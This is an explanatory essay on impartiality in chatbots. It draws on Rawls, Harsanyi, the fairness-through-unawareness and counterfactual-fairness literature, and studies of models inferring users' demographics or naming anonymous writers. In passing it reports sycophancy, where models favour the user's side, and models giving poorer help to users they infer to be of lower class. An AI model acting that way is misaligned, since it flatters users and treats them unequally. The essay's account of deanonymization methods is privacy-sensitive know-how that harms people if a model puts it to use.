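# Can a language model act impartially when it can infer who it is talking to?

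## What impartiality toward users means, and what a chatbot can know about them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask chatbots many of the questions they would otherwise ask a doctor, a solicitor or a teacher, and the public expects those professions to serve everyone who comes to them on the same terms. Impartiality toward users is the same expectation applied to chatbots. Institutions have often secured impartiality by hiding who the parties are, but this is harder with a chatbot because a person's writing can reveal their sex, age, politics, education or class even when they mention none of these.

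Suppose two tenants ask a chatbot what to do about a landlord who won't return their deposit. One has introduced herself as a retired teacher. The other has said nothing about himself, but he writes in dialect and asked earlier about night-shift pay. If the chatbot gives her the relevant statute and a draft letter but suggests that he talk things over with the landlord, it has treated him unfairly. But giving every user the same answer wouldn't work as a general solution. If she lives in Scotland and he lives in Texas, different laws apply, and a single answer would be useless to at least one of them.

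The moral philosopher Bernard Gert proposed a definition that handles such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), he held that an agent is impartial toward a group, in a given respect, if its actions are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose from them. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a group and a respect. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among the candidates by judging them on merit, and impartial among her children by not considering merit at all. For the two tenants, the group is everyone who asks about a deposit, and the respect is how accurate and thorough the help is. Because Gert's definition concerns only what influences an agent's actions, an agent might satisfy it either by never learning who the parties are or by learning it and giving it no weight.

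### Two veils and a blindfold

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed the best-known device for reaching impartiality through ignorance. In his "original position", imaginary parties agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general findings of economics, psychology and biology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, or how rich their society is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains the veil's purpose by comparing Rawls's parties with John Locke's, who know everything about themselves. In Locke's version, men with property can hold out for a constitution that gives only them the vote, and everyone else may find it rational to accept. Rawls's parties cannot bargain this way because they do not know which group they belong to.

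The economist John Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires and lacks only one fact, which of these people they will turn out to be. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) discusses the accompanying assumption that the chooser should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A rule that would give *n* people welfare *u*₁ to *u*ₙ is then worth their average welfare, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, to the chooser. Rawls thought that the parties would refuse this gamble and protect the worst position. If three people would have welfare of 10, 10 and 1 in one society and 6, 6 and 5 in another, Harsanyi's chooser picks the first for its higher average (7 against 5.7), while Rawls's parties pick the second because its worst-off person does better. One reason Rawls hid everyone's desires from the parties is that a chooser who takes desires as given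 will count the prejudiced ones that an unjust society has bred.

Both veils hide the choosers from themselves, whereas the blindfold on statues of Justice hides the people who stand before the judge. She knows who she is and has no stake in the case. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) note the objection that nobody can stand behind Rawls's veil, then discuss blinding used in practice. Orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen have raised the proportion of women they hire. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision on guilt, though the record weighs heavily in the sentence.

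A chatbot, like a judge, has no personal stake in a tenant's dispute over a deposit, so hiding its own place in society from it would accomplish nothing. What needs hiding is who the tenant is. The problem is slightly different when a user describes a quarrel and asks who is right. Models tend to favour the user's side because it is the user's, which researchers call sycophancy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) likens this to people's self-serving bias. Something close to Harsanyi's veil would work here. The model could have both parties' full stories, provided it could not tell which party was the user.

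### Whether impartiality needs real ignorance

In an older tradition, the impartial judge is allowed to know everything. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith described a man who would lie awake the night before losing his little finger but sleep soundly after an earthquake destroyed China. The man would still be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Smith argued that people can correct their lopsided feelings by viewing both interests "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either side, and that habit has made this so easy that they hardly notice doing it. The man in Smith's example knows throughout that the finger is his own, although philosophers sometimes class the impartial spectator with Harsanyi's chooser, as a figure who does not know their own identity.

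Smith wanted the spectator to be well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* observes that real onlookers misjudge from ignorance as well as from interest. The twentieth-century "ideal observer", a descendant of Smith's spectator, also knows every non-moral fact relevant to the judgment.

Courts also rely on judges to disregard things they know. A judge sitting without a jury may hear inadmissible evidence and must then decide the case as if they had not heard it. Appeal courts ordinarily presume that judges do this.

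Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people can disregard what they know. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned how a historical or clinical episode turned out rated that outcome as more probable than people who had not. This effect, known as hindsight bias, persisted when Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failures, one of them from 2025, and one success, from 2021, with 890 participants. The success replicated the experiment most relevant here, in which people were told to disregard what they knew. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) groups hindsight bias with the "curse of knowledge" and other biases in which people find it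 hard to ignore privileged information when they try to reason like someone who lacks it.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested the legal presumption in experiments with judges, reported in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). The judges had trouble disregarding demands made during a settlement conference, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal convictions, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. This information affected their decisions even when they had ruled it inadmissible. But they did disregard evidence that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. They could also decide whether the police had had probable cause for a search without being influenced by what the police found, the same kind of hindsight problem that Fischhoff's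 participants had failed to overcome.

A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues covered 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, of how jurors respond when a judge tells them to disregard evidence. According to the passages quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, the evidence still had a small but robust effect. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it.

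The human evidence therefore suggests only that an instruction to disregard a fact often leaves part of the fact's effect in place, and that legal training does not reliably prevent this. Language models may not have the same weakness, but researchers can test for it more directly in a model than in a person, because they can delete a fact from a prompt and run it again, which they cannot do with a judge's memory. Christian and Mazor use the model's answer without the fact as a blind baseline for measuring what it does when the fact is present. This makes the comparison possible for a single decision, whereas an experiment with judges can show only that a group who knew something decided differently, on average, from a group who did not.

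### Choosing an AI's principles from behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied Rawls's device to choosing an AI's principles, a stage before it answers questions. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies using a tree-harvesting game. Each participant belonged to a group of four whose fields differed in richness; the other three members were in fact bots. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in adding to the harvest. It could help the players who started worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant working in the richer fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while others learned it only afterwards.

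In the second study, which analysed 776 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The effect appeared in three of the other four studies, including one in which participants knew that the other players were bots. It was not significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only the charts of outcomes. When participants were assigned a new field after the first choice and asked to choose again, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position the first time.

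Weidinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning about fairness. In their first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. The comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, since participants explained themselves after choosing, and fairness is an obvious reason to give for having voted to help the worst off. Participants also chose between only two principles, so it is unclear how they would have treated a compromise such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone.

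This procedure limits what the people choosing the principle know, but the assistant still has to find out who is worst off before it can help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Brad Hooker's distinction between impartiality in choosing rules and impartiality in applying them. On Hooker's account, an agent fails to apply a rule impartially when partiality leads the agent to depart from the distinctions the rule treats as pivotal. A rule that every tenant should get full and accurate information about local law makes location pivotal, but not class. A company could adopt that rule behind a strict veil of ignorance and still run a chatbot that applied it more generously to the retired teacher.

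### What reaches the model

A chatbot can learn about its user from four sources. The first is the current message, including its spelling, its vocabulary and any personal details the user thought relevant. The second is the earlier turns of the conversation, which usually remain in the model's input, so the question about night-shift pay is still there when the deposit comes up. The third is stored memory, which many chatbots have. It adds notes or extracts from past conversations to new ones, so a remark from last spring can accompany an unrelated request. The fourth is the instructions of the operator, the company that offers a service built on the model. Users do not normally see these instructions. A homework service may use them to state that its users are between eleven and fourteen, and a bank may use them to supply the customer's name and type of account.

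The model receives all of this as a single input, and the user writes only part of it. Someone who leaves every personal detail out of a message may still be recognisable from information stored in memory or added by the operator.

An identity cue is anything in the input that points to who the user is. Users may state a cue outright ("I am a retired teacher") or imply it, for example through a first name, a dialect or a history of past topics. Implicit personalization, a term from *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024), occurs when implied cues change an answer and the user has not asked for the adjustment. In the paper's example, a user asks what color a football is. The American spelling suggests that the user is American and that the answer is "brown", while a user who writes "colour" is more likely to mean a black and white ball.

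Much research on bias in language models concerns people whom the model is asked to judge. In Christian and Mazor's demographic experiments, for example, a model decides in 65 scenarios whether someone should get a loan, a promotion or some other benefit. First-person fairness is fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Unfair treatment of users is often less visible, because no application is turned down. The second tenant gets a polite and plausible reply and has no way of knowing that the retired teacher got a better one.

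Researchers look for such differences with a swap test. They keep the request fixed, change only the identity cue and compare the answers. The group gap is the average difference between the answers that two groups of users receive. Computer scientists have several formal criteria for judging whether it is fair, and these partly conflict. The test is straightforward when the cue is stated, since an experimenter can replace "retired teacher" with "warehouse worker" and leave the rest alone. Implied cues are harder to isolate because they lie in the wording of the request itself. Jin and colleagues could not directly change a model's estimate of who was asking, so they rewrote each request in the style of the other group, kept the meaning constant, and tested whether the paired answers differed.

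A difference found in this way has two possible sources. The model may have inferred that the user is American and answered accordingly. Or the spelling "color" may appear more often near mentions of brown footballs in the model's training text, which would shift the answer without any inference about the user. The spelling is then a proxy, a feature that correlates with group membership and can reproduce its effect when nothing names the group. The user receives the same answer either way, but stopping the model from guessing nationality would help only in the first case.

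### Differences that users want

A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue should get simpler words than a physics student, and few people would call that partial. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal helps explain why. A court that gave every defendant a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally but not as equals, because it would ignore what each was entitled to. The child and the student are both entitled to an explanation they can follow.

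No definition of impartiality lists the differences that should count. John Stuart Mill described impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that should influence the case in hand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as an example of circularity. To judge which differences should count, Jin and colleagues suggest asking whether the adapted answer does more good than the plain one, and for whom; whether using that fact about the user would break a law, such as one against discrimination; and whether people would accept the practice if they knew of it. They regard the football answer as welcome, and think it plainly wrong for a model to give educational help of a different standard to users from different social backgrounds. They place between these the case of a user who believes misinformation and gets answers that match it, which pleases the user but harms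 society.

The same cue can call for opposite responses from a chatbot. Short sentences and uncertain spelling may come from a child who needs an easier explanation, or from an adult with little schooling who wants the full answer but gets a thinner one. Withholding every sign of age and education from the model would protect the adult but deprive the child of the easier explanation. Hertwig and colleagues cite a comparable case outside chatbots, in which risk assessments that ignore sex overstate the danger that women will reoffend. Asking users how much detail they want would often resolve the problem without requiring the model to guess who they are.

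## Why leaving identity out does not hide it

The simplest way to stop a system from favouring a group is to withhold group membership from it. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the view that an algorithm is fair so long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes, such as race or sex. The idea comes from systems that work on tables. A lender, for example, can delete the sex column from its records before training a model on them.

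A chatbot's input has no separate column for a person's group. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore restates the criterion as a comparison of outputs, M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ), where M is the model, θ its parameters, X the input and X∖A the same input without the mention of the group. The model meets the criterion if removing that mention does not change its output.

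Companies often rely on unawareness as a defence. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Apple Card. Several married couples complained that the wife had received a much lower credit limit than her husband, and Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Even if this was true, it did not answer the complaint, because other facts in an application can indicate the applicant's sex.

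Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) reject unawareness for this reason in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They call the problem redundant encoding, meaning that the remaining features together contain the information that was deleted. In their example, deleting the fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had found that the declared preferences of a man's male friends predicted his own. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because their residents are poor or not white, relies on the same kind of encoding, with address in place of race. Dwork and colleagues add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised it.

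Text makes the problem worse. Anthis and colleagues argue that unawareness is impossible by design for language models, because the writing they learn from is full of signs of identity. Removing these signs also damages the text. If a sentence says that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides her origin but also removes the reason the trip was easy. Implicit signs are even harder to remove. For example, people of lower social status tend to use first-person pronouns more often, and an editor could not remove those without rewriting nearly everything.

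Dwork and colleagues propose to treat similar people similarly instead. Someone first has to specify a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people for the task at hand. The system may give two people different chances of each outcome only within the limit D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), where M(*x*) is the set of chances it gives *x* and D measures how far apart two such sets are. Two tenants with the same deposit dispute under the same law would be at distance zero, so they would have to get the same quality of help. Agreeing on the distances is hard. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set them, which is easier to imagine for credit than for everything people ask a chatbot.

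### Counterfactual fairness

Leaving identity out can even introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues show this with the example of an insurer predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour and leaves race out, it overcharges members of that race.

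A numerical example, which is not from the paper, shows why. Let *A* be +1 for people of that race and −1 for everyone else, with equal numbers of each. Let *U* be aggressiveness, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let a driver's taste for red be *X* = *A* + *U*. Suppose the true accident cost is *U*. The best linear prediction from *X* alone is then *X*/2. Two drivers of different races who both have an aggressiveness of 2 have tastes of 3 and 1, so the insurer predicts costs of 1.5 and 0.5. An insurer that also uses race can compute *X* − *A*, which gives the correct cost of 2 for both drivers.

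Similarly, a reader who knows that a message is in dialect can attribute an unfamiliar verb form to the dialect, while a reader who doesn't know may take it for carelessness.

Kusner and colleagues offer counterfactual fairness as a better criterion. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership does not cause held constant. As a formula:

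P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This must hold for every outcome *y* and every other group *a*′. Ŷ is the decision, *A* the protected attribute, *X* the other observed facts about the person and *U* the unobserved background factors. The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute is set to *a*′ and its consequences are recomputed. Both sides are conditional on the same *x* and *a* because both concern the same actual person.

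Checking the criterion takes three steps. For the driver with *X* = 3 and *A* = +1, the insurer first infers that *U* is 2, then changes *A* to −1, and finally recomputes what depends on *A*, which lowers *X* to 1. The price based on colour alone falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so it fails, while the price based on *X* − *A* stays at 2 and passes. According to Kusner and colleagues, the simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only facts that the protected attribute does not influence.

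### When the writing itself comes from the person's background

That recipe would leave a chatbot with almost nothing to base an answer on. A person's schooling, region and class influence their vocabulary, their spelling, what they ask about and how much they explain. If the tenant who writes in dialect had grown up in another class, he might have phrased his question differently, or owned his home and never asked it. Anthis and colleagues make this point in criticizing experiments that convert prompts from standard American English into African American English and treat the result as the counterfactual. They argue that a realistic counterfactual would differ in more than writing style, including in ways that aren't visible in the text.

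A narrower, more usable version of the criterion separates the routes by which group membership may affect a decision into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues judge the route through choice of department acceptable because they regard that choice as the applicant's own, but an effect of sex within a department would be unacceptable.

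*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) distinguishes a proxy, such as a name, from a "resolving" variable, such as department choice, which makes an influence of the protected attribute acceptable. Data cannot settle which variables belong in which class. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes the sorting as a deliberate judgement about which influences are fair.

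For the tenants, a sensible rule would be that the answer can depend on what the request means but not on its style. Two messages that report the same dispute in the same place should then get equally good help, however they are written. Jin and colleagues come close to testing this with their rewritten requests. The rule works less well when style should affect the answer, as with a child's short sentences.

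Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more fundamental objection to causal diagrams with an arrow from sex to department choice, which assume that someone's sex could change while the other relationships in the diagram stayed the same. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex, including the social expectations attached to it, are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. If so, it is unclear what "the same applicant, but male" means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that the counterfactual approach may need an incoherent theory of what race is. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers a possible reply using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal relationships fixed and trace a change back to different earlier circumstances. This avoids assuming that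 sex or race could be changed on its own.

The objection is weaker against swap tests than against claims about what a person's whole life would have been like. A swap test edits a text, and changing a name or a verb form is well defined whatever race or sex turns out to be. But the result shows only how the model responds to that edit. Concluding that it holds for a social group requires a further argument.

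### How weak cues add up

A single cue in someone's writing usually reveals little. Bayes' rule gives the amount that several of them reveal together:

odds after the cues = odds before × ratio for cue 1 × … × ratio for cue *n*

The ratio for a cue is how many times more common it is in one group's writing than in the other's. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are over sixty, so the odds that a user is over sixty start at 1 to 1. The user's messages contain five cues, such as a formal greeting and two spaces after each full stop, and each is twice as common among the older users. If the cues are independent within each age group, the odds become 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. One cue alone would give 67%. Deleting one of the five lowers the probability only to 94%, because the other four still give odds of 16 to 1.

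Weaker cues add up much more slowly. With a ratio of 1.2 each, five cues give odds of about 2.5 to 1, or 71%. It would take about nineteen to reach 97%, which is a lot to find in one short question but not in months of stored conversations.

The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one user in ten is over sixty, the five strong cues raise the probability that this user is over sixty to 78%, and the five weak ones raise it to only 22%. With the weak cues, the best guess is still that the user is younger, even though every cue suggests an older user.

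These figures assume that the cues are independent, but real cues rarely are. People who open with a formal greeting are also likely to sign off formally, whatever their age, so the sign-off adds little information once the greeting is known. Each cue's ratio should therefore be calculated given the cues before it. If the first cue doubles the odds and each of the other four multiplies them by only 1.2, the result is about 4 to 1, or 81%, rather than 97%. If the five cues always appear together, they count as one and the probability stays at 67%, so treating them as independent would make a reasoner far too confident.

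The arithmetic shows how much an ideal reasoner could infer if it knew all the ratios. A model may infer less, and it may not use what it infers when it answers.

### A gap without any recognition

A model can also treat two groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another have discussed job search earlier in the conversation, and that this topic raises the salary a chatbot suggests from $70,000 to $71,000. The average suggestion is then $70,600 for the first group and $70,400 for the second, a gap of $200, even though the model responds only to the topic. These numbers are invented. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that talk of job search in real conversations was associated with lower suggested salaries, not higher ones.

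Now suppose that a different model does not use the topic, but infers the user's group correctly and adds $200 for members of the first group. Its average gap is the same. An auditor can tell the two models apart by comparing users who have discussed the same topic. The gap disappears within topics for the model that responds to topic, as the Berkeley gap did within departments, but stays at $200 in every topic for the model that infers group. With real users this comparison is less conclusive, because a gap that remains may come from another proxy that the auditor has not measured.

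A swap test changes the user's stated group and leaves the rest of the conversation alone. The topic-driven model passes because it gives identical answers. The gap between groups appears only among real users, because their conversations differ too.

The two models need different remedies. For the one that recognises groups, a developer can remove names, rewrite messages in a uniform style, interfere with the model's internal representation of the group, or tell the model to disregard who is asking. None of this would change the $200 gap in the other model, which could fully follow an instruction to ignore identity and still produce the gap. For that model, the developer has to break the link between topic and salary, for example by having it use only the post, its location and the applicant's experience. Starting a new conversation would help in both cases if the cues were in the old one.

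To decide whether to break that link, the developer again has to judge which influences are acceptable. Whether a user once talked about job search has no bearing on what a job pays. But a user who has said they must find work this week might reasonably get more cautious advice about how hard to bargain, even if such users are more common in one group.

Research on language models suggests both mechanisms operate. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), three models gave advice on health, salary and law, and also guessed the user's race from the same prompts. One of them, OLMo-2, never guessed "Black" for a prompt in African American Vernacular English, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three. Compared with standard English, the dialect raised its average outcome by 4% and 8% on two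 of the tasks and lowered it by 8% on the third. OLMo-2 might still hold information about race that it does not report when asked, so this is good evidence for a proxy effect but not proof of one. The prompt's reading level predicted the answer in all nine of the study's combinations of model and task, and the model's guess about race did so in seven.

There is also some evidence that developers can reduce a model's stereotyping without impairing its ability to recognize demographic groups. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, had the model Gemma-2-9B match names and professions with demographic groups, then switched off selected internal features. In some cases, this made its pairings of professions with race and gender less stereotyped without making it worse at telling which group a name suggested. In others it backfired, and removing one set of features increased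 the model's bias about how much education different jobs require. The tasks were also simple word pairings, which are much less complex than advising a user.

### Three measures of partiality

Three measures are commonly used to judge whether a model has become less partial: the group gap, the share of requests for which swapping the identity cue changes the answer, and the average distance of answers from the blind baseline, in either direction.

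Suppose a chatbot suggests a salary for each of four jobs, once with a cue that the user is a woman, once with a cue that the user is a man, and once with no cue. With no cue, it suggests $60,000 for every job. The table shows its answers, in thousands of dollars, before and after two hypothetical remedies.

| | To women | To men | Group gap | Answers that change | Distance from blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
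| Original | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60, 64 | $1,000 | 25% | $500 |
| Remedy A | 62, 58, 62, 58 | 58, 62, 58, 62 | $0 | 100% | $2,000 |
| Remedy B | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | $0 | 0% | $10,000 |

Remedy A closes the group gap, but every answer now depends on the user's sex. Women are told to request $4,000 more than men for the first post and $4,000 less for the second. Dwork and colleagues criticise equality between groups because it can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. Remedy B treats women and men identically but changes the advice for all of them. If $60,000 was about right, some of them will now lose an offer by asking for too much. Christian and Mazor found a similar conflict in practice, where some instructions to disregard race and sex reduced group differences but moved decisions further from the blind baseline.

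A regulator worried about pay inequality will care most about the group gap and its size among real users. The share of answers that change is closer to Gert's definition of impartiality, but it counts a $1 difference the same as a $10,000 one. Testers also have to compare that share with how often answers change when they run an identical prompt twice, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

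Using distance from the blind baseline as a measure assumes that the baseline is a good standard. The baseline may be bad advice, in which case moving away from it is an improvement. It may also depend on a guess about the user's identity. When Tonneau and colleagues gave models prompts with no identity cue and offered "Unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 usually chose it, but LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 guessed that nearly every user was white. For models like these, the baseline may be the answer they give to white users. And when the cue is the user's dialect, the tester can't remove it without rewriting the message in another style, usually standard English, which then becomes the baseline.

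## How much models can tell about a writer from text

By 2023, the best language models could guess many facts about strangers from their online comments. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected the comments of 520 Reddit users, about eleven comments each. They had nine models guess eight facts about each writer: age, sex, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. GPT-4, the most accurate, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that they live in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common. Even after a commercial tool had removed the place names it could detect, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

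Staab and colleagues read the Reddit profiles and used their own guesses as the correct answers, without asking the users, so 85.5% is the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with people. The people had more to go on, because they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for difficult cases. But they also made the test easier by taking comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal details and scoring the models only on facts of which they were at least "quite certain". That left 1,066 facts, or about two of the eight for each person, so GPT-4's accuracy on the other six is unknown. GPT-4 could nearly match a careful human reader on the facts such a reader could infer, at about a hundredth of the cost.

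### Naming the writer

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) have since tried to get models to identify writers by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the remaining text to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others. They also tried it on published interviews in which 33 scientists discussed their research. By their own checking, it named nine correctly and two wrongly. They warn that the Hacker News users were easier to find than most, since people who link an account to their real name may never have cared much about anonymity.

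Messages to chatbots are usually much shorter than a forum history. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users, with a median length of 98 characters. The study trained small classifiers on most of these prompts and tested whether they could match a new prompt to its writer. With about 830 people to choose from, the best system was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Performance was far worse on the more realistic task of deciding whether a prompt came from any of the known users at all. The best method wrongly rejected about 38% of prompts from known users and wrongly accepted about 38% of prompts from other people, compared with 50% for random guessing.

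Word choice identified people better than the general meaning of their prompts did, which Patel and colleagues attribute to stable personal habits. Part of the effect may come from people who paste the same opening into every request, which makes them easy to recognise. The dataset also distinguished users by internet address, so people sharing a connection may have counted as one. Matching a prompt to someone's earlier prompts is a different task from working out that person's age or class. A company could do the matching with its own records, but a chatbot with a new user has no earlier prompts to compare.

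The tests that attracted the most public attention came in April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the model correctly identified her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished political column. It also identified her from about 500 words of a fantasy novel and from a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier. A friend got the same result for the column on another computer, which makes it unlikely that the model was using her account details. The columnist Megan McArdle then tried her own drafts. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), she reports that the model needed 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 of another to identify her, but only 124 words of her eulogy for her mother.

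Models have had mixed success at identifying less famous writers. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 reliably named even a very minor internet writer. The follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reported that other people who repeated the test had very different success rates, and that the next version, Opus 4.8, often refused to guess and never guessed correctly. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, had blogged for over ten years, but Claude could not identify Mills from a full published post, even though the text accidentally included the blog's title. Mills suggests that the model recognises the style of a niche and then names its best-known writer. Some of Piper's tests fit this explanation. When she submitted messages by a friend who had published little, the model named Piper and another member of the friend's circle.

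Such near misses also matter for impartiality, because a model that mistakes one member of a circle for another may well be right about the writer's profession, education and politics.

### Why published authors are an easy case

These anecdotes come from people who chose to test themselves and write about it, so a much larger experiment gives a better idea of who is recognisable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web search and no list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

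Those averages combine very different rates for different writers. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the time when the writer had no profile there. The researchers also asked models how familiar they were with each person's name. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of fewer than 2% of texts by people whose names it described as unfamiliar.

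Published authors are easy to identify because the model has probably read a lot of their writing with their names attached, so a new text only has to resemble something it has already seen. Subject matter also narrows the candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a new research paper and asked it to name two people who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract instead. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named one of them 76% of the time.

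A model that recognises a columnist from her writing may also have information from public sources about her age, her politics and where she went to university, so it doesn't need to infer these from her style. If a tenant writes in dialect and has published nothing, the model has only his messages to work from.

If a model refuses to name a writer, that is weak evidence that it cannot do so. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they accessed the same model another way. Training a model to decline such requests may not reduce its ability to recognise the writer.

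### Guessing groups from a single conversation

Most people who use chatbots are closer to the second tenant than to Piper, and models have done much worse with them. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese model with public weights, real conversations from the PRISM dataset. The participants came from 75 countries and described themselves in a survey. The model had to choose one option for each of seven attributes of the participant. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused for about 500 more, mostly on controversial subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the model, for always choosing the most common group, and for choosing at random.

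| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the commonest group | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Kimi beat the simple strategy only for gender and English proficiency. Proficiency unsurprisingly came out best, because it is the only listed attribute that the writing itself displays. Beating random choice means little here, because when most users are young men, a model can do it by nearly always answering "male" and "18 to 34". Kimi did overuse the most common answers.

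When guessing ethnicity, Kimi was right in 4.8 fewer conversations per hundred than if it had always given the most common answer. When it gave a different answer, it misclassified people from the largest group more often than it correctly identified people from smaller ones.

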